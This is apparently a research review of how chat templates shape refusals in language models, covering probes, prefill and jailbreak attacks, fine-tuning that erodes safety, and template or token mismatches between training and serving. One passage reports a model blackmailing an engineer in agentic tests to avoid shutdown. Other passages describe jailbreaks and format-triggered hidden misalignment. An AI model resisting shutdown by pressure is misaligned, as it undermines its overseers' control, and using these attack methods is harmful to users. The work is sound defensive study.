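In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on the template region when they refuse. They studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens, so differences in length could not explain the results.

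They first measured attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and collects information in proportion to those weights, which add up to 1. For head h in layer ℓ, Leong and colleagues added up the weights A that the last prompt token T gives to the positions i in a region R, and averaged over n prompts:

α_R(ℓ, h) = (1 ÷ n) · Σⱼ Σᵢ Aⱼ(T, i), summed over prompts j = 1 … n and positions i in R

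The region is either the request or the template region. The attention shift is the difference between the two kinds of prompt:

δ_R(ℓ, h) = α_R(ℓ, h) for harmful prompts − α_R(ℓ, h) for harmless prompts

A positive shift means a head attends more to a region when the request is harmful. Across the models, the largest shifts were positive for the template region and negative for the request. For instance, one head in Llama-3-8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the role word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

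Because attention weights add up to 1, less attention to the request means more attention elsewhere, so the two shifts are partly the same change. The weights also don't show whether the information affected the answer.

Activation patching can show this, because it changes the model's internal values and measures the result. The model processes a harmful prompt, but at chosen places the researchers insert values recorded from a harmless one. The indirect effect of a value v on a score m is

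IE = m(harmful prompt, with v from the harmless prompt) − m(harmful prompt)

Here m measures the model's inclination to comply. Leong and colleagues computed it by projecting the prompt's last hidden state onto the difference between the average states for harmless and harmful prompts. This score distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98.7% accuracy on average, so it could serve as a substitute for generating and judging full answers, which takes more compute.

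The researchers patched the information that attention heads collect from either the request or the template region, starting with the most influential heads. Patching a few heads in the template region moved the score far toward compliance, while doing the same in the request made little difference. For most models, a wide gap between the regions remained as they patched more heads.

This experiment shows where the last token gets its information when the model decides whether to refuse, but it does not show that the model recognises harm only in the template region. The template tokens come after the request, so their states already contain information from it. When the researchers patched the request, they left those states unchanged, so any sign of harm stored there was still available to the last token.

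The effect also appeared in complete answers. With harmless values in the template region and the harmful request unchanged, the models complied at least about as often as they did under three established attacks. The difference from the attacks was clearest for two Llama-3 models that had resisted some of them. Leong and colleagues suggest that such apparently strong safety training may depend more on a shortcut through the template.

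They also tried to detach the safety check from the template. They applied a harm detector, built from hidden states in the template region, to each token of the answer as the model wrote it. Whenever the detector's score passed a threshold, they added the harmful direction to the hidden state, which pushes the model toward refusing. The table shows success rates for three attacks: AIM, a fixed role-play prompt; AmpleGCG, which appends a computed string; and PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request.

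| Model | Attack | Normal | With the check detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The large reductions show that signs of harm remain usable after the template region ends. But the test covers only two models. All three attacks also leave the template in place, so the test doesn't show whether the same check would restore refusals on text without a template.

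### Harm stays readable when refusals weaken

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, it should be possible to damage one without the other. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found this in models that refused less after further training on harmless data. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, code, mathematics or medical questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

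They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state and score how harmful the request is. They trained these on each original model at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template, just before the answer. They then applied the probes to the fine-tuned versions without retraining them, because a retrained probe could find the information again even if fine-tuning had changed how the model represented it.

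Cao and colleagues report two measures of how well the probe works. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The separation d′ is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, relative to their spread:

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) ÷ pooled standard deviation

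They divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original to get the share of the separation that remained.

At the last token of the request, harmful and harmless requests were separated with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The separation there stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original size. At the last token of the template, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation, compared with 0.87 for models whose refusals held. The separation shrank because harmful requests moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed where they were.

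Individual requests show the same pattern. A score of 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests, and 1 is its average for harmful ones. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's score for a request for tools to collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the end of the template but rose from 0.84 to 0.90 at the end of the request, and the model complied. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30 at the end of the template, but the model still refused, so a low score makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

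Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement in several ways. The table gives the median share of the separation that remained in each case.

| Measurement | Request, refusals weakened | Request, refusals kept | Template, refusals weakened | Template, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe retrained on each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
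| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The retrained probe recovers part of the loss at the template, so some of the information had changed form and some had weakened. The last row is a control probe for whether a request is long, which is unrelated to harm. It also got worse at the template in every fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs this position in general, which makes sense because each training answer begins there. The harm probe stands out because its results closely track refusals. Across the 138 models, the separation at the template shrank as harmful compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

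This evidence is only correlational. A probe shows what information a hidden state carries, but the model may not use that information. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. They also trained and tested every model in its own chat template, so their experiment does not test format mismatch. It is relevant here because it shows that refusals can weaken while the distinction between harmful and harmless requests remains intact in the hidden states at the request.

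The near-perfect scores depend partly on the choice of requests, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections and a probe can pick up differences in style. On unfamiliar collections, the original models' request probe had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96, but at its original threshold it flagged only 27–51% of the harmful requests. An operator using such a probe to monitor a model would need to recalibrate the threshold on realistic traffic.

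The template probe had the opposite fault. It flagged 97–99% of unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. The score at the end of the template therefore seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse more than whether the request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that tries to link the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model that detects harm also refuses.

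### Bringing refusals back with the assistant header

Prefill attacks offer another way to test the role of the template tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, as shallow alignment predicts. When they then inserted the assistant header, the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, in the middle of the harmful answer, many models started refusing again.

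Their method uses this as a check about every 100 tokens. The server copies the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the server stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill, but with the header inserted it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

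The model showed no refusal hundreds of tokens into its answer, but it refused when it was again at the start of an assistant turn. So "shallow" seems to describe distance from the nearest header more than distance from the start of the answer. On this reading, shallow alignment and reliance on the template are the same habit, which the model learned where its training answers began.

A second version of the method uses a probe to read the hidden state at the inserted header, without generating any text. These probes classified conversations as harmful or harmless with over 99.5% accuracy, and consistently outperformed probes on the last token of the answer itself. The role word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal, while an inserted line break was much less informative. That could help explain why Llama-3 kept its refusals under ChatML, which puts the word "assistant" in the same place,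 even though its special tokens have no special meaning for Llama-3. This explanation can't apply to every model, because Qwen3 lost many refusals under ChatML.

With a 500-token harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests on its own and 90.8% with the header inserted. Self-review also worked: when the server instead asked the model whether its previous answer was harmful, it caught 99.2% of the answers. In both cases, the model could recognize the harm but had to be prompted to act on it.

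Zhang and colleagues' probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, one of the datasets that weakened refusals for Cao and colleagues. The two results are compatible because, although the separation that Cao and colleagues measured had shrunk, harmful requests still nearly always ranked above harmless ones at the end of the template (AUROC of at least 0.981). Zhang and colleagues also used a learning rate one-twentieth of Cao and colleagues', and their probe's input included 100 tokens of the harmful answer as well as the request.

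The probe adds only about 25 milliseconds per check, and it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The probe needs access to hidden states, which some hosted models don't provide. A user may receive some harmful text before the first check.

### Models that reason before answering

The experiments so far mostly concern models that answer immediately, but a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which puts many tokens between the template and the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that this text affects whether the model refuses. When the researchers fixed a particular chain of thought and sampled the answer repeatedly, the model's decision was much more consistent. The decision therefore could not have been complete at the end of the template.

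*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that reasoning mattered less. Passages that looked like deliberation about safety had limited influence on the final answer, and thinking did not consistently improve safety decisions. This can be consistent with the earlier finding if the outcome depends on something in the chain of thought other than its apparent deliberation, such as how it begins. Until that is clearer, results on the template region of ordinary chat models are weak evidence about reasoning models.

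### Other formatting that triggers behavior

Other behaviors besides refusal also depend on format. Developers assemble training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behavior, and the examples in a collection often look alike. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to associate each behavior with how its examples look. They traced several cases of this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data.

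In one of Tülu 3's mathematics collections, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. In that collection, 65% of the answers used a Python program for algebra. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the program 50% more often. It had no way to run the program, so it made up the results, which lowered its accuracy.

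A second test changed only the style of 1,500 logic questions, adding labels such as "Context:" from a collection that taught short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B's results barely changed. Because Qwen2-7B had different training, the cause is probably Tülu 3's training data rather than the difficulty of the new format.

The most direct evidence comes from retraining. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples corrected questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues removed the 250 examples, or added questions of the same form with true premises, the false denials became less common. The model had learned to deny the premise of any question in that form, because nothing in the data showed when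 a denial was wrong.

These are mostly single-turn conversations in which a behavior appears where it should not. Lost refusals are the reverse, but they could come from the same gap in the data. If every refusal example uses the same template, the model cannot learn from those examples that the template is irrelevant. The retraining result suggests that adding refusals in other formats would help, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' adversarial training.

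### From chat to tool use

For many models, the largest change of format is now from conversation to agentic work, where the model calls tools and acts over many steps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that fits the pattern. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the harmlessness training consisted of chat without tool calls. In tests that gave it tools in fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They considered whether other parts of the training had encouraged this, and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible.

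Their later experiments show that chat training can nevertheless carry over to agentic tasks. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations without tools, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The rate of misconduct in the agentic tests fell from 22% to about zero. This dataset had 3 million tokens, while a dataset of scenarios modelled on the tests needed about 85 million for a similar result.

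Most of the difference came from the content of the examples. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, even though the examples had the same chat format. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers taught the model reasons it could apply elsewhere, whereas ordinary demonstrations taught it only what to do.

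Some of the useful training was not in chat format. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, then gave it general chat training. The blackmail rate in the tests fell from 65% to 19%.

This evidence weakens any claim that safety training works only in the format used during training. It doesn't show that models still refuse without the template, because the tests used prompts with the correct tokens and measured the model's own misconduct, not its refusals. The tests also changed the situation along with the format, so a model might fail because the dilemma is new to it rather than because the prompt contains tools.

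One experiment came closer to changing the format alone. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training conversations with harmful requests, kept the user's messages, added tool definitions that were useless for the request, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Mixing in these conversations improved results on the agentic tests by a small but significant amount, compared with training on the plain versions. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it doesn't show which of the two helped, but both are easy to vary in a set of refusal examples.

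## Choosing the template when fine-tuning an aligned model

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and how much depends partly on the template. In tests on models from 2023, the safest approach was to fine-tune without the safety prompt (a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful answers) and add it only at deployment. Later studies support parts of this advice, but none of those discussed here repeats the original tests on newer models.

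### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Most teams that fine-tune a model start from one that already refuses harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two such models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly, both general collections of instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and counted the share that scored 5.

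Training on Alpaca raised this share from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Training on Dolly raised it somewhat less, to 12.1% for Llama-2 and 23.9% for GPT-3.5. The researchers followed the official training recipe for Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the share further.

The earlier experiments used the same system prompt in training and testing, so the drop in refusals must have come from the fine-tuning. But this left open whether a different prompt would have preserved more refusals. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They also objected to Alpaca as a test case because training on it cut Llama-2's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 83% to 26%, and few developers would deploy a model after such a loss.

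### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that improved the models' abilities. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, ChatDoctor contains 100,000 conversations between patients and physicians, and OpenOrca contains varied questions with reasoning written by ChatGPT or GPT-4. They used 600,000 examples from OpenOrca.

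In the main experiment, they trained Llama-2 on GSM8K with each of five templates, three times per template, and tested each resulting model with all five. Two of the templates omit Llama-2's instruction markers, and the other three include them. Of those three, "plain chat" contains only the question, "alpaca chat" adds a general description of the task, and "safety chat" adds the safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama-2.

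Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent. The attack success rate is measured on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. Lyu and colleagues built it because much of the damage did not show up on AdvBench. The model trained and tested with plain chat answered 0.3% of the requests in AdvBench but 11.0% of those in DirectHarm4.

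| Training template | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca chat | Tested with safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.8 / 20.3 | 4.8 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 6.5 |
| Plain text | 7.8 / 31.9 | 9.4 / 27.0 | 0.4 / 23.8 |
| Alpaca text | 4.9 / 21.3 | 11.0 / 32.2 | 0.1 / 24.0 |
| Plain chat | 11.0 / 33.4 | 20.5 / 24.7 | 1.1 / 30.0 |
| Alpaca chat | 8.1 / 15.6 | 46.4 / 33.1 | 1.0 / 21.8 |
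| Safety chat | 6.8 / 31.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 | 18.1 / 33.5 |

In every column, the most harmful model is the one trained with that column's template. Using the safety prompt throughout was worse than never using it (18.1% against 11.0%). Training with plain chat and adding the safety prompt afterwards gave 1.1%, but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues' rule, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", is to fine-tune without a safety prompt and then include one in use.

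Using different templates for training and testing does not by itself keep a model safe. The model trained with plain chat became more harmful when the test switched to Alpaca chat. Training with one safety prompt and serving with another also helps little. When the test used Self-Reminder, the model trained with safety chat answered 6.9% of the requests, while the one trained with plain chat answered 0.2%. Stopping the training early also gave a worse trade-off.

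The next table gives DirectHarm4 rates for the other combinations of model and data. The last three columns are for the fine-tuned models, and all the templates are chat templates.

| Model and data | Original model with safety prompt | No safety prompt | Safety prompt in training and use | Safety prompt only in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 0.0% | 11.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, ChatDoctor | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
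| Llama-2, OpenOrca | 0.8% | 36.3% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.8% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.5% | 77.3% | 48.0% | 19.0% |

Following the rule lowers accuracy by less than a point for GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The model fine-tuned on OpenOrca scored 66% on a set of science questions under the rule, compared with 53% when the safety prompt was used in both training and deployment. The rule works less well for Mistral, whose 19% rate is still four times that of the original model. Training Mistral on plain text and then deploying it with the safety prompt reduced the rate to 5.8%, but also lowered accuracy by about two points.

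### Why leaving the prompt out helps

In harmless task data, every answer complies with the request. If the safety prompt begins each example, the model is trained on thousands of cases where immediate help follows that prompt and none where a refusal does. Leaving the prompt out should preserve more of the link between the prompt and refusing that the original developer trained.

This explanation fits the table, but Lyu and colleagues did not test it. They say they don't yet understand the mechanism, and suggest that the model can combine a skill learned in one template with the safety constraints of another.

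### Evidence from newer models

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small chat models on Dolly, either in the model's own chat template or as raw text, and tested them all in the chat template. They used no safety prompt, so they tested only the effect of a template mismatch. The table shows attack success rates on two benchmarks of harmful requests after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

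| Model | Benchmark | Original | Trained on raw text | Trained in chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 28.7% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

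Raw text did better in five of the six comparisons, but the models learned less from it. Their score for overlap with reference answers rose from 20–22 to about 24, whereas training in the chat template raised it to 29–30.

Budathoki and colleagues mainly studied distillation, in which a small model also learns to match a larger model's token probabilities. In these experiments, raw text did better than the chat template in all six comparisons. Training on raw text left the refusal direction in the models' hidden states almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction). The chat template reduced the similarity to between 0.53 and 0.75. These results agree with the evidence that refusals rely on the template tokens, and with Cao and colleagues' finding that the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrinks at those tokens after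 fine-tuning.

Mixing the two formats helped only partly. With half the examples in the chat template, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 38.9%, between the 19.2% for raw text alone and the 51.4% for the chat template alone. But Llama's HarmBench rate was lowest with the mixture, which doesn't fit the trend.

Some of this irregularity may be chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), changing only the random seed moved the share of harmful requests that one model fulfilled from 73% to 82%. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly made both Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 substantially more harmful. Llama lost much less safety when they trained it on its own answers to the same questions, so unfamiliar content or style in the answers seems to cause most of the damage.

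Other recent studies found milder effects on safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3 and Qwen3 models on tasks such as mathematics and science questions. Harmful answers generally increased in the first two epochs and then declined, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended near their starting rates. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared methods that train only a small number of parameters and found that safety fell, held steady or improved depending on the setting.

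A team therefore has to measure whether its own run does damage, and it also has to read some of the answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe.

### Where the protection ends

Pure Tuning, Safe Testing works only while the safety prompt is present. Llama-2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca answered 2.5% of the harmful requests with the prompt and 36.3% without it. An operator can enforce the prompt on its own server, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

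In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model with a safety prompt and tested it without one, the reverse of Lyu and colleagues' approach. The two approaches are compatible because the training data differ. Lyu and colleagues' examples taught a task, whereas Latif and colleagues rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, and the safety prompt made it refuse often enough to be rewarded. Meta had used a related method for Llama-2, generating safe answers with a safety prompt and then training the model on those answers without the prompt.

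A change of format can also hide bad behavior that the training data taught. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and 20% insecure code in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for a Python string, as in the code examples.

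*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports the same weakness in another deliberate mismatch, where the training prompt includes an instruction to show an unwanted trait and the deployment prompt does not. The trait rarely appeared by default, but a system prompt such as "You are evil" brought it back. These experiments used harmful training data, so they don't show that harmless data leaves a similar trigger. They are still a good reason to test a fine-tuned model in its training format as well as its deployment format.

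### Adding refusals to the data

A team can also add harmful requests paired with refusals to its task data. When Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 such examples into GSM8K, the DirectHarm4 rate for plain chat fell from 11.0% to 0.3%, even though the template was the same in training and testing.

The added requests closely resembled those in the test, so the researchers also wrote 100 less similar requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behavior. When the safety prompt was present in both training and use, the refusal examples reduced the rate from 38% to 12%. When the prompt was present only in use, the rate was 5% without the examples and 4% with them. Both measures are worth taking, but the choice of template protected better against requests that the examples did not cover.

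More safety examples don't necessarily help. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 refusals to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5, and the harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still far above the original 5.5%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes BackdoorAlign, which needs only 11 safety examples. Each starts with a secret prefix that the provider also adds to every prompt during deployment. Like the safety prompt, this method fails if users control the whole input.

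### Preparing the training run

Training should start from the model's own template, because a copy that looks identical can produce different tokens. *Tokenization Gotchas*, a set of engineering notes, describes a Llama-2 case in which the training program Axolotl encoded the opening bracket of the instruction marker as token 518, while Hugging Face's template produced 29961. Both tokens decode to the same bracket, and the only visible difference was an extra space after the start token. Comparing the token numbers for a few conversations reveals this kind of error.

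The next choice is **which tokens count in the loss**. The loss mask marks these tokens, which for a chat model are normally the assistant's words and the token that ends its turn. If the user's messages also count, the model learns to write harmful requests too, and it is likely to continue the conversation on the user's behalf. If the end token does not count, answers tend to run on until they reach the length limit.

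In TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training, assistant-only loss is off by default. It requires markers in the template that show where the assistant's text begins and ends, and according to the *TRL documentation*, most templates that come with models lack them. Without the markers, the loss mask may contain no assistant tokens, which leads to an error or to examples that contribute nothing to the loss. TRL can supply a patched template, which developers should compare with the original token by token.

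Some developers instead treat everything before the last message as the prompt and mask it, as in a code sample from the forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*. The model then learns nothing from refusals earlier in the conversation. Developers can detect this problem by comparing the number of refusals in the data with the number that count toward the training loss.

**System prompts and turn structures** should vary across the refusal examples. Otherwise the model may pass tests that use the training prompt but comply with harmful requests when that prompt is absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) has a set of neutral prompts that could serve as an example, although it used them to narrow the triggers of an unwanted trait. The set consists of the standard "You are a helpful assistant", 48 variants and an entry with no system message. The refusals should also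 come at different points in the conversation, and in some examples after tool definitions, which helped in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. Under Lyu and colleagues' rule, the task examples can have varied neutral prompts but not the safety prompt.

### When the length limit removes the refusal

By default, TRL cuts off the end of a training example that exceeds the maximum length, according to *sft trainer*, a copy of its settings reference. This can remove the refusal from a refusal example, since the refusal usually comes at the end.

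In a hypothetical ChatML conversation with a maximum of 1,024 tokens, the user pastes in a report and asks for a summary, and the assistant writes one. The user then makes a harmful request, and the assistant refuses. The loss includes the assistant's words and end tokens, but not the line break after each turn.

| Part | Tokens | Positions | Counted in the loss | Counted after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
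| User: report and question | 705 | 1–705 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant: role marker | 3 | 706–708 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant: summary | 242 | 709–950 | 241 | 241 |
| User: harmful request | 71 | 951–1,021 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant: role marker | 3 | 1,022–1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant: refusal | 32 | 1,025–1,056 | 31 | 0 |

The cut removes the last 32 tokens, which are exactly the refusal. The harmful request and the assistant's role marker (151644 77091 198) remain, with nothing after them. The summary still counts toward the loss, so the mask isn't empty and nothing triggers an error. The refusal example has become an example of helping, and the training loss looks normal.

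Keeping the end instead would save the refusal but remove the first 32 tokens, which are the opening user marker (151644 872 198) and the first 29 tokens of the report. If the conversation had a system prompt, truncation would remove it first, and the model would learn to refuse in a format that a correct server never sends. The problem is visible when a decoded example starts in the middle of a sentence.

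Packing, which puts several examples in one row to save computation, can cause the same damage. One of TRL's packing strategies truncates examples that are too long, another splits them, and a third cuts wherever a row is full. Before training, a developer can check that every refusal is still complete, from its role marker to its end token. If any are cut off, the developer can raise the length limit or shorten the pasted text, then drop any example that still doesn't fit.

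### Saving the template with the model

The tokenizer's files normally include the chat template, so a developer can save the exact version used in training with the weights. If the files contain an older or default template, the model may pass its tests in the training program but refuse less often or answer oddly on the server. The developer can also save the token lists of a few rendered conversations, including a refusal, so that whoever runs the server can compare its tokens against them.

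The safety prompt belongs in the same package if the model's refusals depend on it. MPT, an early open model, had a default safety prompt in its tokenizer that applied whenever the caller supplied no system prompt. Meta removed the default safety prompt from Llama-2's code after release to make the model more helpful. A team that relies on such a default could lose that protection in a routine software update, even if the weights don't change.

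## Serving the same tokens that training used

Engineers have published several cases where the training program and the server turned the same conversation into different token IDs. Most of these reports describe quality problems, such as failed tool calls or answers that never stop. The figures below for accidental faults don't measure refusals, so the effect on safety is unknown.

### Google's recommendation systems

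Google's engineers ran into this problem before chat models existed. The Google Play store ranks apps with a model trained on hundreds of billions of examples, each made up of features that describe the visitor and the app. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Play team compared the training data with the server's logs from the same day and found a few features that were always present in training but always missing from the logs. In an experiment on live traffic, removing this discrepancy raised the install rate on the store's main page by 2%.

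The store had kept working in the meantime. Baylor and colleagues note that small data faults are harder to find than crashes because they lower quality gradually without visibly breaking anything.

Two of Google's remedies carry over to chat models. TFX, the company's machine learning platform, exports every data transformation as part of the trained model, so the server cannot apply a different version. Saving the chat template with the weights serves the same purpose. Zinkevich also advises teams to share code between training and serving, and to log the inputs the model receives while serving, at least for a small fraction of requests. YouTube's home page improved significantly after its team adopted such logging. For a language model, the log should contain the token IDs.

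### The duplicated start token

For models that use a start token, the chat template normally supplies it. If a program renders the conversation as text and then tokenizes it in a separate step, the tokenizer may add a second start token. Hugging Face warns of this in its template guide and recommends either doing both steps in one call or turning off the automatic tokens when tokenizing.

In a forum thread about duplicated start tokens, a user ran the example code for a model with Llama 3's vocabulary and printed the token IDs, which began 128000 128000 128006 882 128007 271. Token 128000 is the start token and should appear once. A reply suggested that the extra copy had little effect on quality, but Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, listed the duplication among the faults that can reduce a model's accuracy.

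Training code can also duplicate the beginning-of-sequence token. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, the developer irvingjr traced the duplication to code that tokenized a rendered conversation again, and pointed out that the fine-tuning program in TRL used the same setting. If training and serving both duplicate the token, their inputs match, and correcting only the server creates a mismatch. A developer needs the token lists from the training run to know whether the server should duplicate the token.

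Software can catch some of these cases. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, warns when a prompt starts with two start tokens, as a user's question in *about bos token* shows. It also removes duplicates, but at first this could fail because the program took two settings from its input instead of from the chat template, according to *common : fix double bos*, a note on a code change.

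### A line break that disappears

The tokens can also change depending on whether the pieces of a prompt are joined before or after tokenization. *Tokenization Gotchas*, which also describes the mismatched Llama-2 bracket, gives an example from a Mistral model. The text is "Ok", a line break and the marker that opens a turn. Axolotl tokenizes the pieces separately and then joins the tokens, which gives 6504 13 32001. A server that joins the text before tokenizing it gets 6504 32001, which is missing the line break (token 13) even though the server's code included it.

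Axolotl works with tokens because it has to mark which of them count in the loss. The server's method is also common and looks correct in the code. The notes recommend decoding the server's tokens back into text just before they enter the model, which in this example reveals the missing line break.

### Phi-4 and its corrections

The files that a developer publishes can also contain errors. In January 2025, soon after Microsoft released the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, listed several errors in the model's files in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025). The files set the end-of-document token as the one that ends an answer, when it should have been the end-of-turn token, and also used the end-of-document token for padding. The template always opened an assistant turn, even when the calling program had not asked for one,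 which most serving programs do not expect.

Unsloth cited equal or better benchmark scores for its corrected version, along with reports from users. These scores do not isolate the effect of the template and tokenizer, because Unsloth had also converted the model to Llama's architecture.

Microsoft checked whether the changes made the model lose any abilities before adopting them. In the discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a Microsoft employee explained that fine-tuning had used the end-of-turn token, but that the model had also seen the end-of-document token in pretraining, which might cause trouble. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, one user complained that the fix had taken almost a month and that many people now had a faulty copy they would probably never update.

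According to a later proposal on the model's page, the corrected Phi-4 could give a right answer and then continue with unrelated text until it reached the length limit. The new settings stopped the answer only at the end-of-turn token, but after the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gave that token a probability of 0.27 and the end-of-document token 0.72. The proposal's author got the same output from several versions of two serving programs, which ruled out the software as the cause, and suggested stopping at either token.

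The correction followed Microsoft's account of the fine-tuning data, but the model still behaved differently. The fault was in the rule for stopping generation, so someone had to read the model's answers to find it, because comparing prompts would not have revealed it.

### Kimi K2 without an assistant turn

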